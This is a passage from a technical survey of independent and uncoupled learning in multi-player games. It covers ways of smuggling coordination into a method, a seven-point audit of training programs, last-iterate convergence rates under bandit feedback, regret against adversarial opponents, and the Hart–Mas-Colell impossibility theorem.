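The storage limit constrains a method that has to work for games of every size, but it barely restricts one experiment on one small game. In the game above, nine stored rewards are enough to record the entire payoff table, and nine is a constant. A player can also get around the limit by packing many numbers into one. If player one adds 2 to each of its nine rewards, it gets the digits 2, 1, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 3 and 2, so the single number 0.214321032 holds the whole table. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim forbid this, which they call "funny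 bit arithmetic", and *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (2013) adopts both the ban and the storage limit.

Players can also send messages through their play. In matching pennies, player two can show heads to send a 1 and tails to send a 0. If player one always shows heads, it can read each bit from its own reward. With exact feedback, player two can send a long message in one round, because player one can calculate player two's probability of heads to as many digits as the feedback provides.

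It is hard to ban this without also banning legitimate methods. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim built their algorithm by splitting a centralised one between the players. At one step, player one needs to know what its actions would earn against a strategy that only player two has. Player two is scheduled to play that strategy in that round, and player one gets the answer from its feedback. The players help each other compute, but they stay within the storage limit and never rebuild the payoff table. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim consider this strongly uncoupled, though they admit to "a certain degree of careful choreography".

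They do not define cheating formally or claim to prove that their rules prevent it. Daskalakis and colleagues also say that the storage condition is challenging to make precise. *The Harder Path* describes its definition of an uncoupled algorithm as a bit informal, because a player could still pass information through its choice of policies.

Even an exact definition can allow the loophole. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) calls learning strongly uncoupled if each player's strategy depends only on the payoff vectors it has received so far. In a "cardinality-aware" variant, each player also knows how many actions the other has. The timetable satisfies this variant because its opening moves are fixed in advance and everything afterwards is calculated from received payoff vectors.

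### Strong independence

Even methods that exploit no loophole may need the players to agree on something beforehand. Daskalakis and colleagues call a method strongly independent if the players do not coordinate to take on different roles, such as different step sizes or exploration probabilities. Their own algorithm is independent but not strongly independent, because the players agree on their step sizes.

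Strong independence would also rule out the timetable above, in which player one changes its action every three rounds and player two changes every round. If both followed the same row, they would play only the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and six of the nine entries would stay unknown.

In a zero-sum game, however, players can take on different roles without being assigned them beforehand. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim suggest that both start by playing at random. In the first round with a non-zero payoff, the player that gains becomes the "row" player and the other becomes the "column" player. This takes one round in matching pennies and an average of 1.5 rounds in the three-action game above if both players choose uniformly. The players still coordinate to break the symmetry, so the method is not strictly "strongly independent", but someone inspecting their initial settings would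 find no difference between them. The method fails when both players receive the same reward, because both would claim the same role.

### An audit of the training program

The following seven checks cover the usual ways in which central information or coordination enters a training program.

1. Shared weights. Look for a network or an optimiser that learns from more than one player's records. If the players share parameters, player two's private trajectories change player one's policy, and each player has a copy of the network that the other is using. Amato points out that the standard implementations of independent PPO, including those behind its impressive results, share parameters and so are not strictly decentralised. Some programs add the player's index to the input so that players can behave differently, but the weights are still common to all.

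2. Shared replay data. Many learners keep past episodes in a replay buffer and train on them again later. Each player should have its own buffer, containing only its private trajectories. A common buffer may give every player the joint record.

3. A critic that sees the global state. Compare the critic's input with the player's observation, entry by entry. If every player observes the whole state anyway, a critic that receives the state gets nothing extra. It does get extra information if the players observe only part of the state, or if its input includes other players' actions.

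4. Shared random seeds. Suppose that both players in matching pennies play 50/50, but draw their random numbers from the same seed and convert them into actions in the same way. They will always show the same side, and player one will win every round, although each policy on its own is an equilibrium policy. Seeds can also coordinate training. Amato describes a method in which each player has its own buffer, but a common seed makes them all replay the same episode at the same moment. No data passes between the players, and Amato places the method in a grey area between decentralised training and CTDE. *The Harder Path* uses a common random draw to decide when both players explore, and V-learning needs shared random bits to play its final policies.

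5. Synchronised phases. Check whether the players have to update together, freeze their policies for the same block of episodes or take turns to learn. A single training loop often imposes this without anyone having planned it. Amato warns that the decentralised methods in the book assume simultaneous updates on the same data by players running the same algorithm, and that they lose their convergence guarantees otherwise. Check also what happens within a phase. Averaging one's own rewards over a block is ordinary estimation, while stepping through all the joint actions is the timetable loophole.

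6. Unequal step sizes. Compare the players' step sizes, exploration probabilities and update frequencies. If they have to differ for the method to work, someone has assigned roles, and the method is not strongly independent.

7. Access to the other player's parameters. Search for any point at which one player's update runs another player's network, differentiates through it or uses a summary of it, such as its entropy.

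A further test is to run each player as a separate process that receives only its private trajectories. A program that relies on shared weights, joint buffers, joint critics or another player's parameters will stop working. The test will not detect a common seed, a schedule or unequal step sizes, because these are already in the players' programs when training begins, so the auditor has to read the code to find them.

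### Labels that do not match the method

In *Learning to Lead Themselves*, Kamthan (2025) trains simulated drones to spread out over a set of landmarks, three of each by default, using a method the paper calls IPPO. Each drone has its own actor, critic and optimisers, and the drones share no weights. However, each critic receives the global state, which combines all the drones' observations with shared features of the environment. An actor's input has 18 numbers, so with three drones a critic's input has at least 54. Kamthan describes the set-up as CTDE, but a reader who saw only the name "IPPO" in a table of results would misclassify it as independent.

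The leak may be small in this task. According to Kamthan, each drone already observes its own position and velocity, the relative positions of the landmarks, and the relative positions and velocities of the other drones. If so, joining three such observations mostly repeats the same facts from three viewpoints. Kamthan also allows the critics to receive joint actions "when needed", which would be a larger leak. In either case, the experiment does not show how well independent PPO would learn the task.

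Pant and Yu's benchmark trains 16 algorithms on games that mix cooperation and competition. It lists seven as independent learners, which use only their own observations and rewards and have "No centralized information channel". As Pant and Yu present them, IPPO, two other actor-critic methods called IA2C and ISAC, and a version of REINFORCE fit this description, but the other three fit it less well.

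- LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, takes into account how the opponent is about to learn. In its simplest form, player one improves V₁(x, y + η∇_yV₂(x, y)), its value after player two has taken a learning step of size η. To calculate this, player one needs player two's parameters y and the gradient of player two's value. Pant and Yu's version computes the inner gradient step with a PyTorch function that runs a network with substituted parameters, which suggests direct access to the opponent's network. Even if player one used an estimated model of the opponent instead, it would need to observe something about the opponent's behaviour that its private trajectory does not contain.
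- SelfPlay_PPO trains a single policy for all players, so it fails the check for shared weights.
- FCP, or Fictitious Co-Play, trains a learner against stored versions of policies from a population. The learner may see nothing but its own trajectory, but the trainer keeps the stored policies and decides which partner it meets.

This matters because Pant and Yu compare independent learners with CTDE methods as two classes. A class average that includes LOLA and self-play does not measure what players can learn from private trajectories. Comparing the best method in each class is safer, because the strongest independent learner in their experiments, ISAC, is one of the four that fit the definition.

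The benchmark also offers three kinds of reward. With "private" rewards, each player receives its own payoff. With "integrated" rewards, it also receives a weighted share of the other players' payoffs, and with "cooperative" rewards, everyone receives the average payoff. A learner can be fully independent under all three, because its reward is whatever the environment gives it. But calculating integrated or cooperative rewards requires collecting every player's payoff, so results with them do not carry over to competitors that keep their earnings secret.

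Labels can be wrong about execution too. Amato explains that the Multi-Agent Transformer needs centralised execution because it chooses the players' actions one after another, using everyone's observations and the actions already chosen, yet researchers often describe it as a CTDE method. A variant called MAT-Dec gives each player a separate policy and is CTDE. Amato also notes that methods described as "fully decentralised" often rely on communication between players during both training and execution, and suggests calling them distributed or networked.

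### Which leaks matter for which claims

Most sharing during training is irrelevant to a claim that the finished policies can act without contact. Joint critics and shared buffers are not used after training, and each player can have its own copy of shared weights. The claim fails if a policy needs other players' observations or a common random draw during play.

The claim that players can keep learning after deployment among other owners' players is much stronger. Another company will not share its player's weights, observations or replay data, so a player whose method needs them cannot keep learning. Synchronised phases are also a problem, because a player's average reward over a block will be misleading if its opponent changes policy halfway through.

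If a claim rests on a theorem, the training setup has to match the theorem's observation model. A positive result for players that see little also covers players that see more. An impossibility result for players that see more also covers players that see less, if the rest of the model is the same. For example, the lower bound in *The Harder Path* assumes that a player never observes its opponent's actions, so it does not apply to a learner whose critic receives them.

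Agreeing on step sizes compromises independence much less than using a joint critic. Over 1,000 rounds of matching pennies, a critic that receives both coins gets 1,000 of the opponent's actions, which show the opponent's current behaviour throughout. Agreeing on step sizes only settles, before the first round, which of the two players learns more slowly. It reveals nothing about the payoffs or what the opponent will do. Daskalakis and colleagues can therefore reasonably call their method independent, as long as they state this exception. The exception still matters in practice because two firms whose pricing programs compete in a market may have nobody to decide which program should learn more slowly.

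## Measuring the cost of not seeing the other player's actions

Players in a setup that passes this audit never see one another's actions, which limits learning in two situations. When both players learn, their current policies approach equilibrium more slowly than they could with visible actions. When a player faces an opponent that need not cooperate, it may have to adopt a weaker goal than low ordinary regret, because that regret can grow linearly with the number of episodes for an exponentially long time.

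### Why play near equilibrium reveals so little

*The Harder Path* uses a noisy version of matching pennies to show where the slowdown comes from. Player one wins 1 from player two with the probability in the table and otherwise wins nothing.

| | Player two shows heads | Player two shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player one shows heads | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Player one shows tails | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Player one does not know ε, which can be anything between −1/12 and 1/12. Player two's equilibrium policy is 50/50 in every case, but player one should show heads with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 59% for ε = 0.05 and 43% for ε = −0.05. Suppose player one knows that ε is one of these two values, but not which. If it keeps showing heads less than half the time when ε = 0.05, or more than half the time when ε = −0.05, player two can hold its winnings to 0.475 a round or less, instead of the 0.5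 it would earn in equilibrium.

What player one can learn depends on player two's policy. If player two shows heads with probability 1/2 + δ, player one wins with probability 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε by showing heads and 1/2 − δ/3 by showing tails. Player one therefore learns about ε only by showing heads, and only if δ is not zero. If player two plays exactly the equilibrium policy (δ = 0), both actions win half the time whatever ε is, and player one could play forever without learning the sign of ε.

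| Player two's policy | Heads wins if ε = 0.05 | Heads wins if ε = −0.05 | Plays of heads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| always heads (δ = 0.5) | 61.7% | 71.7% | about 400 |
| 60% heads (δ = 0.1) | 52.3% | 54.3% | about 10,000 |
| 51% heads (δ = 0.01) | 50.2% | 50.4% | about 1,000,000 |

The last column gives the number of plays at which the midpoint between the two percentages is two standard errors from each. An opponent 0.1 from equilibrium requires about 25 times as many plays as one 0.5 away, even if player one knows δ exactly.

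The number of plays needed grows with 1/(δε)², because each play of heads adds evidence in proportion to (δε)² and player one can determine the sign of ε once the total passes a fixed threshold. If player two keeps δ at 0.5, the total after t rounds is proportional to tε², so player one can detect an ε of about t^(−1/2). But player two is then far from equilibrium. Last-iterate convergence requires δ to shrink as well, because the duality gap is at least |δ|/3 when ε = 0.

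If δ and the smallest ε that player one can detect both shrink like t^(−x), each round adds evidence of about t^(−4x), and t rounds add about t^(1−4x). When x is greater than 1/4, this total shrinks towards zero, so player one never reaches the threshold. The best possible rate is therefore t^(−1/4).

*The Harder Path* formalizes this argument and proves that no method can keep the root-mean-square duality gap over repeated runs below t^(−1/4)/236 in all of these games, even if it only has to do so from some late round onwards. The players may know each other's policies and share random bits. The only restriction is that they cannot use the coins that player two actually shows.

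Once player one sees those coins, it can estimate the four entries of the table separately, and δ no longer matters. Near equilibrium, each pair of coins comes up in about a quarter of the rounds, so 10,000 rounds give about 2,500 results per pair and an error of about 0.01 in each entry. If the player solves the estimated game and plays the solution, the gap shrinks at a rate of about t^(−1/2). Cutting the gap to a tenth then takes 100 times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many at t^(−1/4).

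Hiding the other player's actions does not slow the convergence of the average of past policies to equilibrium. Ordinary bandit algorithms achieve a rate of about t^(−1/2) using only each player's private records. Convergence slows only when the policies used during learning must themselves converge, because the players then give up the lopsided play that would have been informative.

When rewards are noisy, the timetable loophole does not avoid the slowdown, because a player that plays one action with certainty is far from equilibrium in every round it spends measuring.

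### From t^(−1/8) to t^(−1/4)

Cai, Wei and colleagues published the first convergence rates for this setting in 2023, t^(−1/8) with high probability and t^(−1/6) in expectation. In 2025, Cai and colleagues reached t^(−1/5) with high probability by having the players play averaged policies. Each player privately runs an ordinary learning algorithm that proposes a policy in each round. In round t, the player plays the average of the first t proposals, so the policies played converge if that average does.

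This creates a problem because the private algorithm needs to know what its actions would have earned against the opponent's latest proposal, which the opponent never played on its own. In a two-player game with one state, expected rewards are linear in the opponent's policy, so the player can calculate this. Suppose player two's algorithm in matching pennies proposes 90% heads and then 30% heads. Player two plays 90% in round 1 and the average of the two, 60%, in round 2. Player one's expected rewards for heads are 0.8 and 0.2. Twice the second minus the first is −0.4, which is the expected reward for heads against 30%.

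With exact-gradient feedback, this reduction gives a rate of about 1/t. Under bandit feedback, the players have to measure the expected rewards, and the calculation magnifies their errors. In phase 10, for example, a player multiplies its measurement by 10, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.1. Cai and colleagues therefore keep each average fixed for a block of rounds whose length grows as t⁴, and they mix in a 1/t share of uniformly random play so that every action comes up often enough. After phase t the gap is about 1/t, but the players have used about t⁵ rounds, so the gap after T rounds is about T^(−1/5).

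Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems*, extend the reduction to players who choose points in convex sets, and obtain a convergence rate of t^(−1/4) with high probability. But their players receive more informative feedback. If each player in matching pennies shows heads 90% of the time, player one receives its expected reward of 0.64 instead of a single +1 or −1. Maiti and colleagues warn that results for the two kinds of feedback are not directly comparable.

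*The Harder Path* reaches a rate of t^(−1/4) under ordinary bandit feedback with an explore-or-exploit method. In most rounds, both players play their current estimate of an equilibrium policy. In the others, both explore by running one round of EXP3-IX, a standard bandit algorithm. Each player's estimate is the average of its policies from the exploring rounds. In round t they explore with probability t^(−1/2). By round 10,000 they have explored about 200 times, so the error of their estimate is roughly 1/√200, or 0.07, leaving constants aside. The 1% chance of exploring in that round contributes √0.01, or 0.1, to the root-mean-square gap. Both contributions shrink like t^(−1/4).

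The root mean square gives heavy weight to rare large gaps. In a plain average, a 1% chance of a gap of 1 counts as only 0.01, so the players can explore more often. With an exploration probability of t^(−1/3), the expected gap also falls as t^(−1/3), and *The Harder Path* proves that no method has a faster rate by this measure. Maiti and colleagues cite the lower bound in this form, which is why it appears in the literature with two different exponents.

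The players have to explore in the same rounds. If each explored independently 1% of the time, they would explore together only once in 10,000 rounds on average. A player would nearly always be exploring against an opponent close to equilibrium, and would learn little from that opponent's play. One random number u between 0 and 1, given to both players before the game, is enough to coordinate them. Each player keeps a running total that starts at u, adds each round's exploration probability to it, and explores whenever the total passes a whole number. With u = 0.6 and a constant probability of 0.25, the totals are 0.85, 1.10, 1.35, 1.60, 1.85 and 2.10, so the players explore in rounds 2 and 6. Averaged over u, the probability of exploring in each round is exactly the intended one.

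*The Harder Path* acknowledges that players with a common seed are not uncoupled in the usual sense. The method also has to recompute average policies at almost every round, although avoiding averaging is a main reason for wanting last-iterate convergence. The paper's other method, regularised EXP3, needs neither a seed nor averages, but the players must fix the number of rounds T in advance. Its guarantee at round t is of order T^(1/4)/t^(1/2). With 100 million rounds planned, this guarantee is trivial until about round 10,000 and reaches the promised rate only near the end. Cai and colleagues point out that a guarantee for the final round alone is easy to get, because the players can run any no-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds and play the average in round T.

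Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, removed both limitations. In each round, a player does the following:

1. It plays an action drawn from its current policy and observes its loss.
2. It divides the loss by the probability of that action, which gives an unbiased estimate, and treats the losses of its other actions as zero.
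3. It adds a push that keeps every action's probability away from zero. The push is inversely proportional to the probability, so it is 50 times as strong for a 1% action as for a 50% action.
4. It updates its policy. The step size shrinks like t^(−3/4) and the push, apart from a logarithmic factor, like t^(−1/4).

The push comes from a function called the log-barrier, which is the negative of the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities. Regularised EXP3 uses entropy instead, and rare actions can destabilise it. If a player takes an action that had a 1% probability and loses 1, its estimate of the loss is 100. The analysis with entropy multiplies the square of this estimate by the action's probability, which gives 0.01 × 100² = 100. The analysis with the log-barrier multiplies it by the square of the probability, which gives 0.01² × 100² = 1, and the result never exceeds 1 however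 rare the action is.

Because of this stability, the gap stays below a constant times log(t) · t^(−1/4) in all rounds at once, with any chosen level of confidence. Both players must run this method, but they share no random bits and need not know when the game will end. Fiegel and colleagues do not calculate the constants. They expect them to be high in theory but conjecture that they would be reasonable in practice.

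### Regret against an opponent that need not cooperate

All these rates assume that both players run the prescribed method. If someone else controls the opponent, a player can still try to keep its own regret low, but Tian and colleagues proved that this may take exponentially long. Over K episodes of H steps with hidden actions, there are games in which any algorithm has an ordinary regret of at least the order of

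min{√(2^H · K), K}.

The regret therefore grows in proportion to K until K is around 2^H, which is about a million episodes for H = 20 and about a billion for H = 30. The games are otherwise tiny, with at most two states per step, two actions for player one and four for player two.

Slightly simplified, the construction is a combination lock. At each step, one of the two states is on track and the other is not. A secret list of H moves determines which action keeps player one on track, and player one receives a reward only if it is still on track at the end. Before every episode, player two randomly chooses which state will be on track at each step. It can carry out any such plan because its four actions are the four ways to assign a next state to each of player one's two moves.

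The states look like coin flips to player one, whatever it does. Only the final reward is informative, and a failure rules out just one of 2^H combinations. Yet the same combination opens the lock in every episode, so the best fixed policy in hindsight always earns the reward.

If player one could see player two's actions, it could find the combination one step at a time, because those actions make the next state depend on player one's move on track but not off track. However, Tian and colleagues note that minimising ordinary regret is computationally hard in general even with visible actions. They also stress that the lower bound does not apply when both players run the designer's algorithm, because then neither player scrambles the states.

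Tian and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard, now called Nash-value regret:

Σ_k [V* − V₁(π₁ᵏ, π₂ᵏ)].

Here V* is the minimax value, the most player one can guarantee against any opponent. In the lock example, player two can always stop player one from opening the lock, so V* is 0 and player one meets the standard without opening it. In matching pennies, a player that shows heads half the time against an opponent that shows heads 90% of the time has zero Nash-value regret, although the best response would earn an average of 0.8 more per round.

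The standard can be even weaker in games that are not zero-sum, where V* is the most reward player one could guarantee itself if all the others worked together against it. In Chicken, a driver can guarantee 2 a round by always leaving, so the standard is 2, but each driver averages about 4.67 in the equilibrium where both randomise.

Tian and colleagues used a version of V-learning that gives recent episodes more weight and obtained a Nash-value regret of about H²(SA)^(1/3)K^(2/3), where S is the largest number of states at any step and A is the number of player one's actions. This result holds when K is at least H³SA. The formula omits logarithmic factors and an H²S term that does not grow with K.

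A player that meets this standard may still do badly against a weak opponent. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a stricter benchmark, the empirical Nash value. This is the value player one could guarantee if player two were limited in each state to the policies it used there. Suppose player two in matching pennies shows heads 90% of the time in half the rounds and 60% in the other half. The benchmark for ordinary regret is 0.5 a round, which player one would earn by always showing heads. The empirical Nash value is 0.2, which player one would earn by showing heads against the 60% policy. The ordinary Nash value is 0. If player two never changes its policy, regret against the empirical Nash value equals ordinary regret.

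The algorithm in the February paper restarts itself when its results suggest that the opponent has changed. Ignoring factors other than K, its regret against the empirical benchmark is about

min{√K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK)}.

L is one more than the number of times the opponent switches policy. C is the total distance, over all steps and episodes, between the opponent's action probabilities and one fixed minimax policy. The algorithm does not need either number as input. Over a million episodes, the formula gives about 1,000 for a fixed opponent, 3,200 for one that switches nine times, and 10,000 (the old K^(2/3) rate) for one that changes constantly.

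*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) explains that earlier methods had not improved on K^(2/3) regret because they estimate the value of each state from past visits, and these estimates lag when the opponent changes strategy.

Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 in each of the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 0 in each of the last 10,000. Its average reward falls only from 1 to 0.99. A player using this running average to choose an action at the previous step would therefore estimate the state's total reward over the last 10,000 episodes at almost 10,000, when it was actually 0.

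A shorter memory reduces the lag but makes the estimates noisier. With a memory of W episodes, the player loses about W to the lag and about K/√W to the noise. The two losses are equal at W = K^(2/3), where each is 10,000 in this example.

The November algorithm avoids the lag by keeping a huge collection of candidate tables. Each candidate predicts the future losses from every state and has its own policy. After every episode, the algorithm shifts weight towards candidates whose predictions are consistent from one step to the next. In each state it plays a mixture of the candidates' policies, chosen to limit the worst mismatch between predicted and actual losses under any transition rule. It considers any transition rule because players who cannot see the opponent's actions cannot rule one out from their own records.

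With high probability, the regret is about H^(3/2)S√(AK), again against the empirical benchmark, where S is the total number of states across all steps. Both players must commit to a Markov policy before each episode, and player one must know H, K, the states and its own actions. The opponent may know the game and the algorithm, and may see player one's policy before choosing its own, but it cannot foresee random draws.

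A lower bound of order H√(SAK) on this kind of regret holds even for a single learner with no opponent, so hiding the opponent's actions does not change how fast the regret must grow with K.

However, the algorithm is impractical because the number of candidates can reach (HK + 1)^S, which is about 10^80 for ten steps, 1,000 episodes and 20 states. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can match the bound.

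### Budgeting samples

For two learning players in a one-state game, the most useful measure is the factor by which the number of rounds must increase to halve the duality gap.

| What has to be near equilibrium | Rate | Factor for half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| current policies, visible actions | t^(−1/2) | 4 |
| average of past policies, hidden actions | t^(−1/2) | 4 |
| current policies, explore-or-exploit, expected gap | t^(−1/3) | 8 |
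| current policies, log-barrier, high probability | t^(−1/4) | 16 |
| current policies, average-to-last-iterate reduction, high probability | t^(−1/5) | 32 |
| current policies, 2023 method, high probability | t^(−1/8) | 256 |

Suppose a pilot run has a gap of 0.2 after 10,000 rounds and the target is 0.05, which means halving the gap twice. Reaching the target would take an estimated 160,000 rounds in total if the average policy is enough or if the players can record each other's actions. If the current policies must reach the target and actions are hidden, it would take an estimated 2.56 million rounds at a rate of t^(−1/4), or about 10 million at t^(−1/5).

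Extrapolating from a pilot is safer than using the constants in the theorems. For two actions per player and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for regularised EXP3 in *The Harder Path* is about 7.1 · T^(−1/4), so it guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after about 25 million rounds. The paper's bound for average policies needs about 18 million rounds for the same gap, so comparing the two at this gap shows very little of the difference between their rates. For a gap of 0.01, the bounds need 250 billion and 3 billion rounds respectively.

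A particular game may also be easier than the worst case. The t^(−1/4) argument relies on an equilibrium at which player one's actions earn the same reward. If each player has one clearly best action at equilibrium, rewards stay informative and the gap may fall faster. Measuring the gap at several points in the pilot would help show which rate fits.

Dividing regret against an arbitrary opponent by the number of episodes, K, gives the average shortfall per episode. Halving that shortfall takes four times as many episodes if regret grows as √K and eight times as many if it grows as K^(2/3). But a bound with a better rate can still be larger than one with a worse rate when K is small enough. With ten steps, ten states per step and five actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2020 bound of Tian and colleagues is smaller than the November 2026 bound up to about 50 million episodes,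 though the 2020 bound uses the weaker benchmark. At one million episodes, the 2020 bound works out to a shortfall of about 3.7 per episode, out of a maximum possible reward of 10.

Since the November algorithm is too large to run, a realistic estimate of regret is K^(2/3) against an opponent that changes constantly and √(LK) against one that changes rarely. A planner who needs low ordinary regret against any opponent should first compare K with 2^H. With H = 30 steps and K = one million episodes, 2^H is about a billion, and no algorithm can guarantee low ordinary regret if the opponent's actions are hidden.

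## Choosing a reachable equilibrium in one-state games

The convergence rates above apply to two-player zero-sum games. With arbitrary payoffs, a planner first has to check whether the players can reach a Nash equilibrium. Under a large class of learning rules they cannot, even if they see each other's policies.

### The impossibility theorem

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied rules that change the players' policies continuously over time. If x stands for everyone's current policies and uᵢ for player i's payoff function, the rule is

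dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ).

Player i sees all the current policies and knows its own payoff function. The rule is uncoupled because Fᵢ does not depend on anyone else's payoff function. It is also smooth and deterministic, and it depends on the current policies but not on earlier ones. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no such rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game that has exactly one equilibrium. They count a rule as convergent only if small deviations from equilibrium die out exponentially.

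One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan. Three players each show heads or tails. Player one wants to differ from player two, player two from player three, and player three from player one. Player i earns aᵢ for showing heads against tails, 1 for tails against heads, and 0 for a match. In Jordan's game every aᵢ is 1, and the proof also uses games in which the aᵢ are slightly above or below 1.

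Three players in a circle cannot all differ from the next one, so in equilibrium they all randomise. Player three is willing to do so only if heads and tails earn it the same. If player one shows heads with probability x₁, player three earns a₃(1 − x₁) from heads and x₁ from tails, which gives

x₁ = a₃/(1 + a₃).

Player one's equilibrium policy therefore depends on player three's payoffs and not on its own. It is 50% heads if a₃ = 1 and about 52.4% if a₃ = 1.1. The contradiction follows in four steps:

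1. Vary a₃ and keep a₁ and a₂ at 1. The other two players' equilibrium policies stay at 50/50, while player one's takes every value near 50/50.
2. A convergent rule has to stand still at an equilibrium, so F₁ is zero at each of these points.
3. Player one has the same payoff function in all these games, so it follows the same rule in all of them. In Jordan's own game it must therefore stand still wherever it is near 50/50, as long as the others play 50/50.
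4. The derivative of F₁ with respect to x₁ is therefore zero at the equilibrium of Jordan's game. The same argument applies to the other two players.

These three derivatives form the diagonal of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small deviations from equilibrium develop. Deviations die out only if all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. But the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is zero here, so at least one of the three eigenvalues has a positive real part unless the matrix is singular. The definition of convergence excludes that case.

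Under gradient ascent, each player changes its probability of heads at a rate equal to the slope of its expected reward, so dx₁/dt = 1 − 2x₂, dx₂/dt = 1 − 2x₃ and dx₃/dt = 1 − 2x₁. The eigenvalues of this system are −2 and 1 ± 1.73i. If all three players start at 51% heads, they drift back to 50/50, but almost any other small deviation spirals outwards, growing about 2.7-fold per unit of time.

These players already see one another's policies but not one another's payoffs, so showing independent learners the other players' actions would not remove the obstacle. The obstacle remains even when the range of possible payoffs is narrow, because the proof works with games arbitrarily close to Jordan's. It does not arise in zero-sum games, where a player can infer its opponent's payoffs from its own.

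If all players knew all payoff functions, they would have enough information to agree on one equilibrium and move straight towards it. But Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that computing a single step of this rule is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. They conjecture that every rule guaranteed to reach Nash equilibrium has steps that are hard to compute.

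### Forecasts, randomness and short memory

The theorem does not cover some rules because they store more than the current policies. In Jordan's game, suppose each player extrapolates the current trend in its rewards and responds to the rewards it expects half a time unit ahead. With ideal forecasts, the eigenvalues of gradient ascent become −1 and −1 ± 1.73i, so all small deviations die out.

Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, prove that extra internal variables of this kind can stabilise any isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, under a mild regularity condition. But the players have to start near the equilibrium, and the rule has to be fitted to the game. They construct two four-player games with the same payoff matrices, where the players' payoffs depend on each other in a circle in one game and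 in pairs in the other. No single rule can be exponentially stable at the mixed equilibria of both games.

Random choices make a general search possible. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, let players see everyone's past actions and start with games that have a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises. Each player remembers two rounds and follows this rule:

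- If all players repeated their actions in the last two rounds and its own action was a best response, it plays that action again.
- Otherwise, it chooses an action uniformly at random.

Once the players play a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they keep playing it. If they play any other combination of actions twice in a row, at least one player is dissatisfied and chooses its next action at random. The players find a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one.

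Remembering one round is not enough in general, for much the same reason as in Jordan's game. A player that is already best-responding has to keep its action, because the others' payoffs might make the current actions the only equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell give a game in which this requirement keeps the players away from the equilibrium forever. One round is enough in two-player games where every best response is unique.

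The two-round rule is practical only in small games. If one of M joint actions is an equilibrium, random play takes about M + M² rounds to hit it twice in a row. That is about 90 rounds for two players with three actions each, and about a million for ten players with two actions each.

For mixed equilibria, players who remember a longer but fixed number of rounds can make their frequencies of play approach an ε-equilibrium, but their current policies may never settle. Hart and Mas-Colell get the policies to settle by giving players a finite memory that they can stop updating, which lets them store the policy they found.

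### Regret testing

Independent learners cannot use these rules, because they do not see whether the other players repeated their actions. Foster and Young designed regret testing for players who see only their own actions and rewards. A hat containing h tickets, each labeled with an action, represents a player's policy. Each "day" lasts s rounds.

1. In most rounds, the player draws a ticket from its hat, plays that action and puts the ticket back.
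2. In a small random share λ of rounds, it ignores the hat and chooses an action uniformly at random.
3. At the end of the day, it compares its average reward from the hat with the average reward of each action in the random rounds.
4. If any action did better than the hat by more than a tolerance τ, the player picks a new hat at random, with a positive probability for every possible hat. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

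Take matching pennies with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Each hat holds ten tickets, a day has 10,000 rounds, 4% of rounds are random and the tolerance is 0.1. Player one's hat contains three heads and player two's contains nine. Typical results for the day are:

| | Player one | Player two |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward from the hat | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Average reward of heads in random rounds | 0.88 | 0.69 |
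| Average reward of tails in random rounds | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Largest estimated gain | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Decision | new hat | same hat |

Player two is satisfied because it is exploiting player one. If player one's next hat contains nine heads, player one will be satisfied and player two will have to search. The players settle only when both pick new hats on the same evening and both get five heads and five tails. This happens in one of 121 joint draws, so the search takes at least 121 days on average, or 1.2 million rounds.

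The players do not know when they have reached an equilibrium. Each action gets only about 200 random plays a day, so on about 1% of days one of them looks more than 0.1 better than a hat by chance, and a player moves away. The players would stay for about 100 days, less time than they spent searching. With 40,000 rounds a day, the daily chance of such a mistake drops to about one in 20 million, while the search still takes the same number of days. Foster and Young prove in general that longer days make the time spent near equilibrium grow exponentially relative to the number of days spent searching.

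Their theorem covers every finite two-player game. For any ε, the parameters can be chosen so that at every sufficiently late time the current policies form an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. This is weaker than convergence, because the players keep leaving ε-equilibrium and returning to it. The required tolerance can also depend on the game, which the players do not know. Foster and Young solve both problems with a version that tightens the parameters in stages. This version converges in probability in all two-player games, but all players have to know the current stage.

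For ε = 0.1 in matching pennies, the proof requires a tolerance of about 0.0002, hats with 54,306 tickets and days of at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ rounds. A computer playing a billion rounds per second would need about 21 years to finish one such day. The example above suggests that much shorter days can work, though without the proof's guarantee.

### Stronger convergence and the cost of hidden actions

Germano and Lugosi, in *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing*, obtain convergence to a single Nash equilibrium with probability 1, in almost all games with any number of players. They make two main changes:

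- A satisfied player still picks a new policy occasionally.
- The test becomes stricter in stages, and after each change a player with low regret searches only near its latest policy, so it does not lose what it has found.

The method also works when players see only their own rewards and estimate their regret from random rounds, as in the example.

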